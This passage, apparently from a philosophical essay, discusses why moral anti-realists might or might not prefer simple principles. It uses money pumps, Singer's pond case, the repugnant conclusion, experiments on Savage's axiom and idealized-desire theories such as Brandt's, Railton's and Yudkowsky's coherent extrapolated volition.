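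Zhao doubts that quasi-realists are entitled to this. The philosopher Michael Smith pointed out that disapproval varies only in strength, and its strength already represents how bad we think an act is. I disapprove of murder more than theft, though I may be equally sure that both are wrong. Nicholas Makins has suggested that a person's confidence could instead be the degree to which her attitudes are unmixed. But the calculation also requires confidence in one moral claim *given* another, and a reason for unmixed attitudes to obey Bayes' rule.

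Zhao presents these as obstacles, not as proof that quasi-realists must fail. Quasi-realists have to overcome most of them anyway, because people do say that they are fairly sure eating meat is wrong, and that they would be surer if suffering were the only thing that mattered. A theory of moral language that can't account for such remarks has a serious problem, whatever we think about simplicity. If quasi-realists can account for them, they may need little more to make the argument for simplicity.

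Sepielli's *Pragmatist Quietism* (2022) argues that much of moral philosophy doesn't represent the world. It resembles a dispute that William James described, about whether a man who chases a squirrel round a tree also goes round the squirrel. Nobody needs to care about the answer to that dispute, but our moral views influence what we do and feel. Sepielli thinks this is enough for moral questions to have right answers, and for us to have reason to think about them rigorously. But a reason to think rigorously isn't yet a reason to prefer simple conclusions, since careful thought might lead to Ross's list.

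### Convenience, fairness and taste

An anti-realist might want simple principles for reasons unrelated to truth. One is that they are easier to use. A theory that both requires and forbids the same act is useless, and ordinary moral judgements do contradict each other. For example, people tend to call a policy safe when told it has a 90% chance of success, and risky when told it has a 10% chance of failure.

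Zhao replies that most people judge everyday moral questions without effort, so a theory would save them little and might even make judging harder. Utilitarianism has only one basic principle, but to apply it directly you would have to predict the results of everything you might do, and utilitarians since Mill have recommended rules of thumb instead. Zhao also thinks that convenience is the wrong kind of reason. If I believe I may kill one person to save five, I can't defend that belief by saying that my theory is easy to apply. And a realist can compare simplicity with fit by how probable each makes a theory, while an anti-realist has no way to tell how many judgements to give up for a given amount of convenience.

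This last objection is weaker than it seems, because the nurse managed to compare jobs without starting from an exchange rate between pay and time. But convenience supports only a modest use of rules. If she had 300 job adverts to sort, she could use her price rule to make a shortlist, which would save her days of work. She has already given her verdict on A and B, so letting the rule overturn it would save her no work.

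Fairness is a more serious reason. The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagines a slaveholder who discovers that a principle based on skin colour matches his intuitions about when a gentleman must help the victim of a whipping. The principle predicts his intuitions but doesn't justify them. It is also about as simple as a principle can be, so simplicity alone can't make a principle good.

Kagan's remedy is to reject "dangling" distinctions, which we treat as morally important but can't explain by any more general distinction that matters. An anti-realist could defend this on grounds of fairness. If I judge Tom harshly for breaking a promise, I should judge Jane just as harshly for the same thing, unless I can point to a relevant difference between them. And if I must explain every distinction by a broader one, I will end up with a few very general principles. So fairness would lead to a simple,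 deep theory without any appeal to moral truth.

Zhao answers that most of us accept some dangling distinctions even after reflection, such as those between friends and strangers and between doing harm and allowing it. Kagan thinks nothing deeper supports the second, which would mean that drowning a man is no worse than standing by while he drowns. Most people reject that conclusion with much more confidence than they have in any general ban on unexplained distinctions, so they have good reason to limit the ban. Explanations also have to stop somewhere, and Kagan himself treats the difference between doing the most good and doing less as basic. If one unexplained distinction is acceptable, we need a reason not to accept five, and "fewer is better" just restates the preference for simplicity that the argument set out to justify.

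Even without a general ban, we can criticise the slaveholder for distinguishing people by skin colour, because we don't think skin colour has any bearing on whether someone needs help. Zhao accepts that reflection will lead anti-realists to drop some distinctions like this, and that they may want to remove contradictions that become a nuisance. Zhao doubts only that such repairs will produce a theory that rejects large parts of ordinary morality.

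Finally, someone may just like simple principles. Jonathan Bennett, an anti-realist, explained his own search for general principles as a wish to be "whole and interconnected". Zhao thinks such a preference can't support moral judgements, because they make demands on other people. If I want to see a film and the rest of the group wants to go to the park, I shouldn't insist on the film. Likewise, I shouldn't condemn people for refusing to kill one person to save five if my only reason is that I enjoy tidy theories and they don't.

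That objection is good in ethics but poor in the nurse's case. Her choice between two jobs imposes little on anyone else, and she doesn't blame other nurses for choosing differently. She may live by one clear rule if she likes the idea, just as she may choose a flat for its view. But then her liking for order is one more preference, which she has to weigh against her attraction to the clinic.

### A taste for consistency

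Carlsmith wonders why an anti-realist should look for a simple principle when the oracle method already fits all her intuitions. Statisticians would call this overfitting, which is a fault only when a model is meant to predict some truth, and an anti-realist thinks there is none here. She can find out what she thinks about a case by asking herself, and if she has no intuition about it, she can deal with it when it comes up.

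One answer is that anti-realists who do ethics happen to care about consistency. Carlsmith objects that consistency would then be just one concern to weigh against others, and nobody treats a plain contradiction that way. The nurse can't both accept the clinic's offer and refuse it, however little she cares about consistency. Nor can she give all her patients equal time and also give extra time to those who are her friends.

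People can break weaker requirements, such as treating similar cases alike, so a taste for order could make a difference there. Carlsmith doubts that it should make much difference. When someone is deciding whether to give most of her money to charity, other people's suffering and her own comfort are at stake, and a taste for order seems too slight a reason to settle the matter.

### Money pumps

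Another answer appeals to self-interest. Suppose the nurse is renting a flat. She takes the nicer of any two flats if it costs at most £100 a month more, and otherwise takes the cheaper one. Flat A is the nicest and costs £1,000, flat B is plainer and costs £900, and flat C is plainer still and costs £800. She prefers A to B and B to C, because in each pair the nicer flat costs only £100 more. But she prefers C to A, because it saves her £200. Her preferences aren't transitive, so no utility function can represent them.

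Now suppose one landlord owns all three flats and charges her £10 for each swap. She pays to move from A to C, then from C to B, then from B back to A, each time because she prefers the next flat. She has lost £30 and is living where she started, and the landlord can repeat the cycle. Philosophers call this a money pump. It looks like a reason for anyone to get rid of circular preferences, whatever they think about moral truth, because nearly everyone has a use for money.

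Carlsmith used to find this argument persuasive but now thinks it is weaker than it looks. In real life, few people meet a landlord who offers exactly the right swaps. If the nurse knows that all three flats are available, she can pick one and refuse to move again. She may lose money if she finds out about the third flat late, but probably not much. Carlsmith suggests that someone who wants more money or influence might do better to practise public speaking.

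Removing the cycle also has a cost. These are the nurse's options, starting in flat A:

| What she does | Where she ends up | Fees | Preference she acts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes all three swaps | A | £30 | None |
| Refuses to move | A | £0 | C over A |
| Moves to C and stops | C | £10 | B over C |
| Moves to C, then B, and stops | B | £20 | A over B |

Staying put seems plainly better than going full circle, because she ends up with the same flat and £30 more. But wherever she stops, she turns down a flat she prefers to the one she has. To remove the cycle, she can reverse any one of the three preferences, and each choice gives a different ranking: A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B. The threat of losing £30 doesn't help her choose between these rankings. Nor can we tell her that she will get more utility by being consistent, because she has no utility function until she breaks the cycle.

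How much she loses depends on where the cycle came from. She may have ignored differences of £100 only to make the comparisons easier. Once she notices that two of them add up to £200, which does matter to her, she can correct her rule and feel that she has lost nothing.

Other cycles are harder to give up. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a woman would rather have a moderately happy child than no child, and no child than a very happy one who needs an expensive operation. But if she had the moderately happy child and the operation were available, she would feel obliged to pay for it and would prefer to. She pays to become pregnant, believing no such operation exists. When she learns that one does, and thinks it is too late to change her mind about the pregnancy, she pays for the operation too. Then she finds out she isn't pregnant yet, and she pays to cancel both. She has spent money to end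 up where she started, but it isn't obvious that she did anything irrational.

A defender of consistency can reply that the preferences were not circular, because having a moderately happy child when nothing more can be done differs from having one and refusing to help. This reply seems reasonable here, but adding enough conditions can make any preferences look consistent, as with the person who wanted an apple one day and an orange the next.

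A better argument against cycles doesn't involve money. Suppose someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. One ticket gives her apples if a coin lands heads and pears if it lands tails. Another gives her oranges on heads and grapes on tails. She should choose the first ticket, because she prefers its prize whichever way the coin lands. But if the second ticket's prizes are switched, so that it gives grapes on heads and oranges on tails, the same reasoning means she should choose the second. The switch doesn't change her chance of getting each fruit. If only the prizes and their chances matter, she therefore has to prefer each ticket to the other.

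So a person who accepts cycles may end up with a contradiction that nobody can act on. She can avoid this by insisting that it matters which fruit is paired with heads, but that is hard to believe. Carlsmith notes, however, that a sufficiently relaxed anti-realist could simply pick either ticket.

### What your choices add up to

In a second essay, Carlsmith gives his own reason for an anti-realist to look for principles. Someone who decides case by case, he argues, can't see what her choices amount to. The nurse could run into this problem in ordinary life. Suppose her hospital asks her each week to work the coming Saturday for £180. Each week she sincerely prefers the money, because she is considering only that Saturday, and one Saturday makes little difference to her son. By December she has worked 40 Saturdays and earned £7,200, which she would never have agreed to in January.

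She needs only a calendar here, but the man in Carlsmith's main example needs a principle. He is eating pork chops when a friend tells him about someone who keeps a dog for months in a crate too small for it to roll over. He is horrified. Then he remembers that farms keep pigs in much the same way, and finds that he doesn't much mind. If he consulted only his intuitions, he could stop there and go on eating.

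Suppose he wants to know why he reacts differently. Perhaps he likes dogs because they have soft fur. If so, he shouldn't mind about a hippo in a crate either, but when he imagines one, he minds a good deal, so the fur isn't the reason. After trying more animals, he finds that the best explanation is that he minds about the animals his culture thinks people should treat well. If he had grown up somewhere that prized pigs and ate dogs, he would probably have had the opposite reactions.

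Zhao's argument doesn't count against this kind of theorizing, because there is a fact for the man to discover. The hippo case is an ordinary test of a hypothesis about his own mind. He has also learned what he will go on supporting if he keeps following his intuitions, which he couldn't have learned from any single verdict.

The man still has to decide whether to eat pork. A realist might call his indifference to pigs a bias, since local custom is a poor guide to moral truth. Carlsmith warns anti-realists not to borrow this argument. All our concerns have causes, including the man's concern for the dog, so finding the cause of a feeling doesn't show that he should drop it. He could accept that custom explains his indifference, say that he cares about the animals his culture cares about, and keep eating pork. Or he could think again about the dog, decide that what upset him was its suffering,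 and notice that pigs suffer too.

Carlsmith thinks the man's feelings don't settle which of these accounts of what he cares about is true. Suppose he never manages to feel much for pigs but gives up pork because they suffer. Then some part of him was able to respond to their suffering all along, and Carlsmith would call that caring. In this sense the man partly chooses what he values.

One problem with this is that people are bad at knowing why they did something, as the man who praised the wrong woman's earrings showed. Someone who gives up pork may believe he did it for the pigs when he did it to impress his friend. We can't tell which from that decision alone. If he goes back to pork when he eats alone, he probably didn't give it up for the pigs.

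The example also supports simple principles less than it may seem to. "Animals that my culture values" was a short, accurate description of the man. He replaced it with "animals that suffer" because he liked what the new principle stood for, not because it was simpler. Zhao allows this sort of local revision.

A simple principle can even make self-knowledge harder. Carlsmith credits total utilitarians with knowing what they are working for, unlike a friend who now calls his own values a big mess. But Carlsmith adds that many utilitarians may be wrong about themselves. A slave-owner who writes that all men are equal also has a simple principle, but it misdescribes how he lives. Pointing this out might lead him to change either his principle or his conduct.

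It would not change Kagan's slaveholder, who could know exactly which principle he follows and approve of it. Carlsmith concedes that anti-realists find it harder than realists do to explain what such a man gets wrong. He also asks people who value consistency how much it is worth, and the same question applies to his own answer, since he concedes that examining your life competes with everything else you could do. The nurse can answer that question for her Saturdays, because checking a calendar takes a few minutes, but it is much less clear how many evenings she should spend on hypothetical cases about hippos.

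### Whether a theory of your values has to fit your feelings

The man with the pork chop accepted a conclusion because it followed from a principle, although he didn't feel that way already. In a LessWrong discussion, Wei Dai argued with two other users, Jack and cousin_it, about whether an anti-realist has any reason to do the same.

Jack held that moral statements express emotions, much as "Mmm, chocolate" expresses a liking. On this view, a theory of your values is a model of whatever produces those emotions, and it should normally fit the emotions as closely as possible. Simplicity matters only if the accurate model takes too long to use. Like Yudkowsky, Jack expected the accurate model to be untidy.

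Dai answered that people sometimes overrule their feelings. A convert to utilitarianism had reported no longer donating to charities that seemed closer to rescuing lost puppies, and Dai presumed that the warm feelings about puppies were still there. Jack thought such people were rare and that most of us adopt a moral theory because it explains feelings we already have. Dai replied that nobody has a ready-made utility function, so anyone who wants one must construct it by deliberate thought. Dai asked why that thought should defer to emotion, and suggested that a person could treat emotions as events that happen in the same head and work out what to value without them. Jack thought this was impossible, because anyone who tried would include emotions among their reasons without acknowledging it.

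In a wager that bears on Zhao's argument, Dai then argued that anyone with even a slight doubt about anti-realism should proceed as if realism were true. You can't get questions about value wrong if they have no factual answers, so your method matters only if they do, and in that case you should reason as well as you can.

Cousin_it replied that Dai cares about more than avoiding mistakes. Abstract reasoning might lead to a morality that Dai would now find abhorrent, and Dai's present values are a reason not to adopt it. This seems right. If there are no moral truths, someone who gives up a verdict she cares about for the sake of a simple theory loses something, even though she hasn't made a mistake. But a weaker version of the wager still works, because someone who gives realism a 30% chance has some of the realist's reason to value simplicity. Zhao's conclusion applies in full only to people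 who are sure that realism is false.

Cousin_it also doubted that morality follows simple laws, because the concept depends on so many accidents that looking for its true meaning may be like looking for the eternal meaning of "paperclip". Dai asked how we know it isn't more like "triangle". Cousin_it answered that the geometric triangle is simple because people picked a simple idea that was useful for jobs like measuring land. On that view, people can have a simple morality if they choose one for its simplicity, but they shouldn't expect to find one already in their heads.

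Dai's hardest question was about someone who could be persuaded either way. In Dai's example, a brilliant psychologist knows of one text that would persuade Dai to build a theory around emotions and another that would persuade Dai to override them. Jack had said that the choice depends on a person's psychological disposition, but here the disposition depends on which text Dai reads first. If the nurse could also be persuaded either way, she can't choose a policy by asking which one feels right, because that would already be letting her feelings decide.

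## When a principle and a judgement disagree

Philosophers have collected sets of claims that most people accept one at a time but can't consistently accept together. Someone who finds such a set among her own views has to decide what to give up, and her feelings may not help, because every claim in it feels right to her.

### The child in the pond

In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), Peter Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. He ought to wade in, even though it will ruin his clothes. Singer argued that people in rich countries are in much the same position towards people dying abroad for lack of food and medicine. Carlsmith sets out the problem as three claims.

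1. It is wrong to let a nearby child drown to avoid ruining an expensive suit.
2. It is not wrong to buy an expensive suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
3. There is no morally significant difference between the two cases.

If claim 3 is true, the two acts are either both wrong or both permissible. But the first is wrong according to claim 1, and the second is permissible according to claim 2, so at least one of the three claims must be false. Any two of them are consistent, which may be why people can believe all three for years without noticing the conflict.

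Hardly anyone gives up claim 1, and Singer gives up claim 2. People who want to go on buying suits usually reject claim 3 and look for a relevant difference, such as that many other people could save the distant child, or that the need abroad never ends. We can test each difference by changing the pond example. If a dozen people are standing around the pond doing nothing, you still ought to wade in, so the presence of other possible helpers doesn't excuse you. But suppose you pass a drowning child every morning and each rescue ruins a suit. After 200 suits, many people would think you had done enough. If they are right, the total cost matters and there is a limit to what you have to give, though that limit would hardly excuse someone who has bought several suits and never given anything.

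### A better world at every step

The second set of claims is about populations. Parfit used "repugnant conclusion" for the view that, for any world full of very happy people, there is a better one in which a vast number of people have lives barely worth living. One argument for it uses three principles.

- Benign addition: a world gets better if everyone's life improves and new people with worthwhile lives are added.
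- Non-anti-egalitarianism: if two worlds have the same number of people, and one has more total well-being, a higher average and a more equal distribution, that world is better.
- Transitivity: if Z is better than A+, and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A.

We can make up numbers to see how they combine.

| World | People | Well-being of each | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 billion | 100 | 500 billion | 100 |
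| A+ | 5 billion, plus 1,000 billion new people | 101 for the first group, 1 for the new people | 1,505 billion | 1.4975 |
| Z | 1,005 billion | 1.5 | 1,507.5 billion | 1.5 |

A+ is better than A by benign addition, because the original people gain and the new people have lives worth living. Z is better than A+ by non-anti-egalitarianism. By transitivity, Z is better than A. But most people judge that A is better than Z, so they have to give up that judgement or one of the three principles.

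Carlsmith points out that the same argument works for a single life if we count years instead of people. The argument then implies that a wonderful human life is worse than an enormously long one that is barely pleasant throughout, like a contented lizard's. So it doesn't help to say that creating people is a special case.

### Refusing to play

The blogger Scott Alexander discussed this argument in a review of the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Alexander compares the philosopher to a mugger who has a proof instead of a gun. In his example, you agree that drowning kittens is worse than petting them and refuse to hand over your wallet, and it follows that you must give everything of value in the world to geese. Alexander would rather keep World A. If someone proved that his commitments required him to let seagulls peck out his eyes, he would "just not do that"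 and look for other axioms. If every set of axioms led to terrible conclusions, he would stop applying them to extreme cases.

Some of this is sensible. People who are good at arguing can make a false conclusion look proven, so it is safer not to act on every argument you can't fault. Carlsmith also agrees that an anti-realist who doesn't want World Z never has to choose it.

But Alexander can't keep both World A and all three principles. He partly accepts this, writing that if he had to play the philosophy game, he would say that creating people whose lives are good but below average is neutral or slightly bad. If it is neutral, A+ is still better than A, because the original five billion people are better off, and the argument succeeds. Suppose instead that each new person makes the world worse by 0.01. Together they subtract 10 billion, more than the 5 billion that the original people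 gain, so A+ is worse than A and the argument fails. But then adding 200,000 people with good lives subtracts 2,000, which is worse than adding one person whose life of torment subtracts 1,000. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion. Alexander expected his proposal to have some problem, and later conceded that he had been doing philosophy like everyone else.

In his second essay, Carlsmith imagines asking someone one question a day. On Monday she says she prefers A+ to A, on Tuesday that she prefers Z to A+, and on Wednesday that she prefers A to Z. On Thursday she says that her preferences are never circular. Everyone likes her answers and nobody takes her money, but no one could have all the preferences she describes. If she later meets someone who worries about future generations, she may dismiss that person's view because it could lead to World Z, believing that her own view has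 no awkward consequences.

Her first three answers are intransitive, like the nurse's preferences among the three flats, but they don't contradict each other. Having intransitive preferences may be unwise, but it is possible. Strict inconsistency would mean both preferring A to Z and not preferring A to Z, which nobody can do. She contradicts herself only on Thursday, when she denies that her preferences form a circle.

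Someone who says "I don't mind being inconsistent" may mean that she will put up with circular preferences and whatever she loses by having them. She can do that. But she may mean that she will keep all three claims about the pond and the suit, which is impossible. She can't blame people who let a nearby child drown, excuse people who buy suits, and also treat the two cases alike.

### What people do when they notice

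Experimenters have studied similar conflicts with gambles. Suppose you will draw one of 100 tickets. You have to make two separate choices, each between a safe and a risky option, with these prizes in millions of pounds:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First choice, risky | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Second choice, safe | 1 | 1 | 0 |
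| Second choice, risky | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people choose the safe option first and the risky option second. This breaks the sure-thing principle, an axiom of the statistician Leonard Savage. In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option you take, so by Savage's principle they shouldn't affect your decision. For tickets 1 to 11, the two choices are identical, so you should choose safe both times or risky both times. The economist Maurice Allais, who devised such problems, thought the mixed pattern was reasonable. A prudent person may care a great deal about a guaranteed million, and in the second choice nothing is guaranteed.

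According to Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, Savage's preferences violated his own theory when he first met Allais's problem, but he then convinced himself that he had made an error. He thought that preferences, being subjective, can't be wrong in the ordinary way, but that "in a different, more subtle sense they can be".

In "Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?" (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would change their minds too. They gave 29 people imaginary choices like these. Those who had broken the axiom then read an argument for it, those who had followed it read an argument for Allais's side, and everyone chose again. In the final round, 17 of the 29 chose Allais's combination. In a second experiment, a different group rated the arguments before choosing. They tended to rate Allais's argument higher, but their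 choices mostly followed Savage's axiom. Slovic and Tversky didn't know how to reconcile the two results.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people about the rules first. They count a choice as a mistake if it breaks a rule and the person wouldn't stand by the choice after understanding both. In their laboratory, 110 people, mostly students, decided for each of six general rules whether to have their choices made according to it or to choose for themselves. The rules included transitivity, independence (which is close to Savage's axiom), and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that if you pick one lottery out of three, you also pick it when one of the others is removed. To find out whether people would accept any rule they were shown, they also offered the opposite of each, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A".

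People then chose between lotteries that had led earlier subjects to break the rules. Finally, they saw each rule they had selected next to any of their choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. Any of these decisions could determine their pay.

On average, about 85% of people selected each real rule and about 10% selected each opposite. But people who had selected a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, a difference that could be chance. The table shows how people who had selected a rule and then broken it responded. (It leaves out the few who did something else.)

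| Rule | Violations | Changed their choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left both as they were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six real rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence, online study | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online study | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

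Overall, people were much more likely to change their choices than to drop the rule, as Savage would have expected. But for the rule closest to Savage's, people changed their choices after only about a third of violations. In the online study of 500 people, participants were just as likely to change their choices to fit the opposite rule, which makes little sense. Some may have followed a rule only because they had already selected it.

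The results of Slovic and Tversky and of Nielsen and Rehbeck can both hold, because people often correct choices that break transitivity, but in both studies they kept most choices that broke independence. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data rule by rule. They found that the rules about transitivity and irrelevant alternatives were the only ones people reliably favoured over their opposites when correcting their choices. They then repeated the experiment online with 451 people, using only the rule about irrelevant alternatives. On average, people corrected 21% of their violations of that rule and 7% of their violations of its opposite. Bayle and colleagues also note that two larger studies have replicated Slovic and Tversky's result.

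Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may keep choices that break independence because they reject the rule, or because they can't see how it applies to a complicated lottery. The difference matters because someone who doesn't understand a rule hasn't rejected it.

People may also stand by a choice if they can see a reason for it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) used lotteries that gave people such a reason. In one pair, both lotteries offered a 20% chance of €30, but the first also had a 42% chance of €9 and the second only a 38% chance. Both otherwise paid nothing. The first plainly has better odds. But there was a 20% chance of drawing a number for which the second paid €30 and the first paid nothing, so someone who took the first might regret it badly. Herweg and colleagues also left out the opposite rules, called the real rules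 "choice assistants", and let people review all their choices, including those that broke no rule.

They studied how 237 people dealt with four rules, which gave 948 cases. In about a quarter of the cases, the person broke a rule and then clearly either corrected the choice or stood by it. In about 70% of those, the person stood by it. Even for transitivity, more people stood by their choices than corrected them. Since the experimenters changed several things at once, we can't tell which change made the difference. They also counted someone as breaking a rule intentionally if she never selected it, broke it and then changed nothing, which would include people who were just tired of the experiment. Nielsen and Rehbeck, by contrast, left out everyone who hadn't selected the rule, including those most likely to reject it. Neither percentage measures how often people in general are mistaken.

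### Where a judgement comes from

Some philosophers think we should settle such conflicts by asking what causes the judgement. In *Moral Tribes* (2013), the psychologist Joshua Greene describes an experiment by Jay Musen that is relevant to the pond example. People imagined that a typhoon had struck a poor country and that they could help by giving money. Of those who imagined being there, 68% said they had an obligation to help, compared with 34% of those who imagined being at home while a friend showed them the same scene by phone. Greene thinks evolution explains the difference, because our ancestors could help only people near them.

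Greene and colleagues (2009) found something similar about killing. They asked whether it is acceptable to kill one man to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. When the only way was to push him off a footbridge, 31% approved, compared with about 60% when a switch would drop him through a trapdoor. In "Ethics and Intuitions" (2005), Singer had argued that we react so strongly to pushing because people have always been able to kill with their hands, while switches are recent. He thought that how long a way of killing has existed has no moral importance, and concluded that we should give the reaction little weight.

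These arguments have the same form:

1. A judgement depends on a certain feature, such as distance or the use of muscle.
2. That feature makes no moral difference.
3. So we should give the judgement less weight.

In "Revisionary Intuitionism" (2008), Michael Huemer proposed distrusting whole classes of intuitions. He thinks that emotion, culture and evolution can easily distort our reactions to particular cases, and that people accept many moderately general principles because they overgeneralize from familiar examples. He puts more trust in formal intuitions, which don't favour any particular way of living. His examples include transitivity and the principle that if two acts are each wrong, doing both is wrong. There is no obvious reason why evolution would have made us believe either of these if it were false.

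Huemer's "In Defence of Repugnance" (2008) accepts the repugnant conclusion. It argues that our verdict against World Z is unreliable because we can't imagine such large numbers. We picture a drab world but don't feel the difference between a billion people and a trillion. This gives us some reason to doubt the verdict, but perhaps also to doubt our judgement about A+, which has as many people as Z.

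Huemer's proposal also leaves a lot undecided. We can keep transitivity and still have to choose between benign addition, non-anti-egalitarianism and our preference for World A. In the case of the pond, a formal rule can require us to treat similar cases alike, but it can't settle whether distance makes two cases different. An abstract rule may also seem obvious only because we haven't thought of a counterexample. The participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment liked independence in the abstract, but then made choices that violated it and often left those choices unchanged.

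Selim Berker's "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" (2009) is about the second step in arguments like Singer's, the claim that a feature such as muscular force makes no moral difference. Brain scans and surveys can show that our judgements depend on force, but they can't establish this claim, which is a moral judgement that somebody has to make by thinking about it. Someone who believes it matters how you kill a man will reject the claim, whatever the scans show. Berker thinks that if we already know a feature makes no moral difference, we can criticise a judgement that depends on it without knowing what happens in the brain.

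Greene accepts that the argument needs a moral premise, but thinks the premise may be much less controversial than the conclusion. If researchers find that juries are more likely to sentence a defendant to death because of his race, nobody needs a theory of justice to see that something has gone wrong. This seems right, and it limits Berker's objection. People often don't know what their judgements depend on, so experiments can give them information they need. But how much they should change their minds depends on how sure they are that the feature influencing their judgement is irrelevant. Most people are sure that race is irrelevant, fewer are sure that physical distance is, and many would say it matters whether you kill someone with your own hands.

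An anti-realist can use the same argument, but in the second step she asks whether she wants the feature to count. The nurse doesn't want a sunny photograph to influence her choice of job, so when she learns that it did, she has a reason to think again.

### Before you give something up

The first step is to write out the claims one by one, as with the pond, and check that they really conflict. You may find that you only ever believed a weaker version of one of them.

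A verdict may be unstable, so it is worth asking yourself again, on another day and in other words, before you give it up. The next step is to change one feature of the case at a time until your verdict changes. You have a reason to keep your original verdict if you would be content to name that feature in a principle, and a reason to give it up if you would be embarrassed to. It also matters how hard the judgement was. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants said that the choices that broke the rule were "the ones that troubled me most", and switched them all to what the rule would pick. A rule is useful in cases like that, but less so when you were confident from the start.

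It also helps to work out what else would have to change. Someone who decides that buying the suit is wrong will probably have to reconsider her holidays and restaurant meals. If she isn't willing to, she may still believe claim 2 and have only stopped saying it.

Before giving up a principle, it's worth checking whether a narrower version would do. The nurse's principle, "interesting work before convenient hours", conflicts with her leaning towards the clinic. If all the jobs she drew it from came before her son was born, her record is weak evidence of what she wants now. She can limit the principle to times when nobody needs her in the evenings, and test this by imagining that her son has grown up. If she would then choose the hospital, the narrower principle fits both her record and her leaning towards the clinic. If she would still choose the clinic, her son isn't the explanation, and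 she needs to look for another.

She shouldn't narrow the principle every time she dislikes its answer, or she will end up with a list of her verdicts. The number of conflicting verdicts she can accept before giving up the principle depends partly on how often her verdicts are wrong, as in the calculation about the ten moral judgements. It also helps to try the principle on cases that nobody chose as counterexamples. World Z is extremely far from ordinary life, and a principle that gives the wrong answer there may still be a good guide to choosing between two health policies.

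It is reasonable to leave the conflict open when no decision you face depends on it, as with World Z, which you will never be offered. Carlsmith describes looking at all the claims about A, A+ and Z together and admitting that he couldn't have them all, without trying to decide which to drop. Afterwards he liked non-anti-egalitarianism less than before, and none of the claims seemed obvious any more. He thinks he wouldn't have noticed this if he had refused to think about the problem.

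Until you resolve the conflict, you shouldn't use any of the claims as a settled premise in an argument about something else, because you could then reach whichever conclusion you liked by choosing which claim to use. Someone who cites claim 3 when she asks her friends for donations but relies on claim 2 when she shops hasn't left the question open.

A practical decision may have to be made before the disagreement is resolved. If the nurse has to answer both employers by Friday, she can take the clinic job without knowing whether her principle was wrong, and write down how she expects to feel about the work in six months. She can put off the theory about buying suits for as long as she likes, but each suit she buys uses money that could have gone to the distant child.

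## How far to follow your own reflection

Someone who leaves a conflict open may hope to see it more clearly later. Several philosophers have built a theory of value on a similar idea. They think that what is good for you depends on your own attitudes, as in the oracle method, but they count the attitudes you would have after some improvement, such as learning all the relevant facts. Philosophers call this improvement idealization. The oracle is now a hypothetical, improved version of you, so you have to infer its answers from what you know about yourself now.

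The theory allows for mistakes without assuming that value exists independently of what people want. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives two examples. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are badly suited. Someone else has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tasted it. Their current desires are a poor guide to what would be good for them, and the desires they would have if they knew more seem a better one.

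### Four versions

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a test of desires that people can partly carry out on themselves. You bring the facts relevant to a desire to mind repeatedly and as vividly as you can. Only the facts should affect you, so praise, blame and other people's encouragement aren't allowed. Brandt called this cognitive psychotherapy, and he counted a desire as rational if it would survive the process. Suppose a man has avoided dogs since one bit him when he was five. He knows that most dogs are harmless, so his desire to avoid them passes Hume's test. But it fails Brandt's if it would fade after he repeatedly pictured the dogs that have walked past without biting him.

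Peter Railton (1986) turned the improved self into an adviser: your good is what you would want your actual self to want if you had full and vivid information about yourself and your circumstances and made no mistakes in reasoning. A LessWrong post co-written by crazy88 shows why the adviser helps. If you want to see a film, you should look up when it starts. Your fully informed self already knows the time, so it doesn't want to look it up, but it would still advise you to.

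In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith's adviser is fully rational as well as fully informed. For Smith, being fully rational includes having a coherent and unified set of desires, so the adviser may drop a desire that fits badly with the rest, even if it rests on no factual mistake. Smith also expects all fully rational people to give the same advice about the same situation, which Railton doesn't require.

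Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, added people's wishes about what kind of person to be. The proposal describes what a very powerful AI should do on behalf of humanity, but much of it is about individuals. Yudkowsky asks what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further in each other's company. He counts only the wishes that these improved people share, and allows only improvements that people would want. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* later restated the conditions more plainly as knowing everything the AI knows, considering all the arguments, and having perfect self-knowledge and better self-control.

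In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, when in fact Fred hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified that he had wanted to kill Steve. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of what Fred really wants.

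Yudkowsky also names three things that can go wrong when we predict what an improved person would want. Spread means the prediction has several possible outcomes. Muddle means the person contradicts himself, like someone who wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the improved person's wish to the person as he is now. He would readily agree if the distance were short, need a long education first if it were medium, and find the wish incomprehensible if it were long.

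### Why improve the oracle

The philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks desires create value would want to improve them. As Sobel reports the argument, it makes sense to put a new battery in your watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, whatever the watch showed would be correct, and you would have no reason to replace the battery. Likewise, if things are good for you because you want them, it is unclear what your improved desires would get right.

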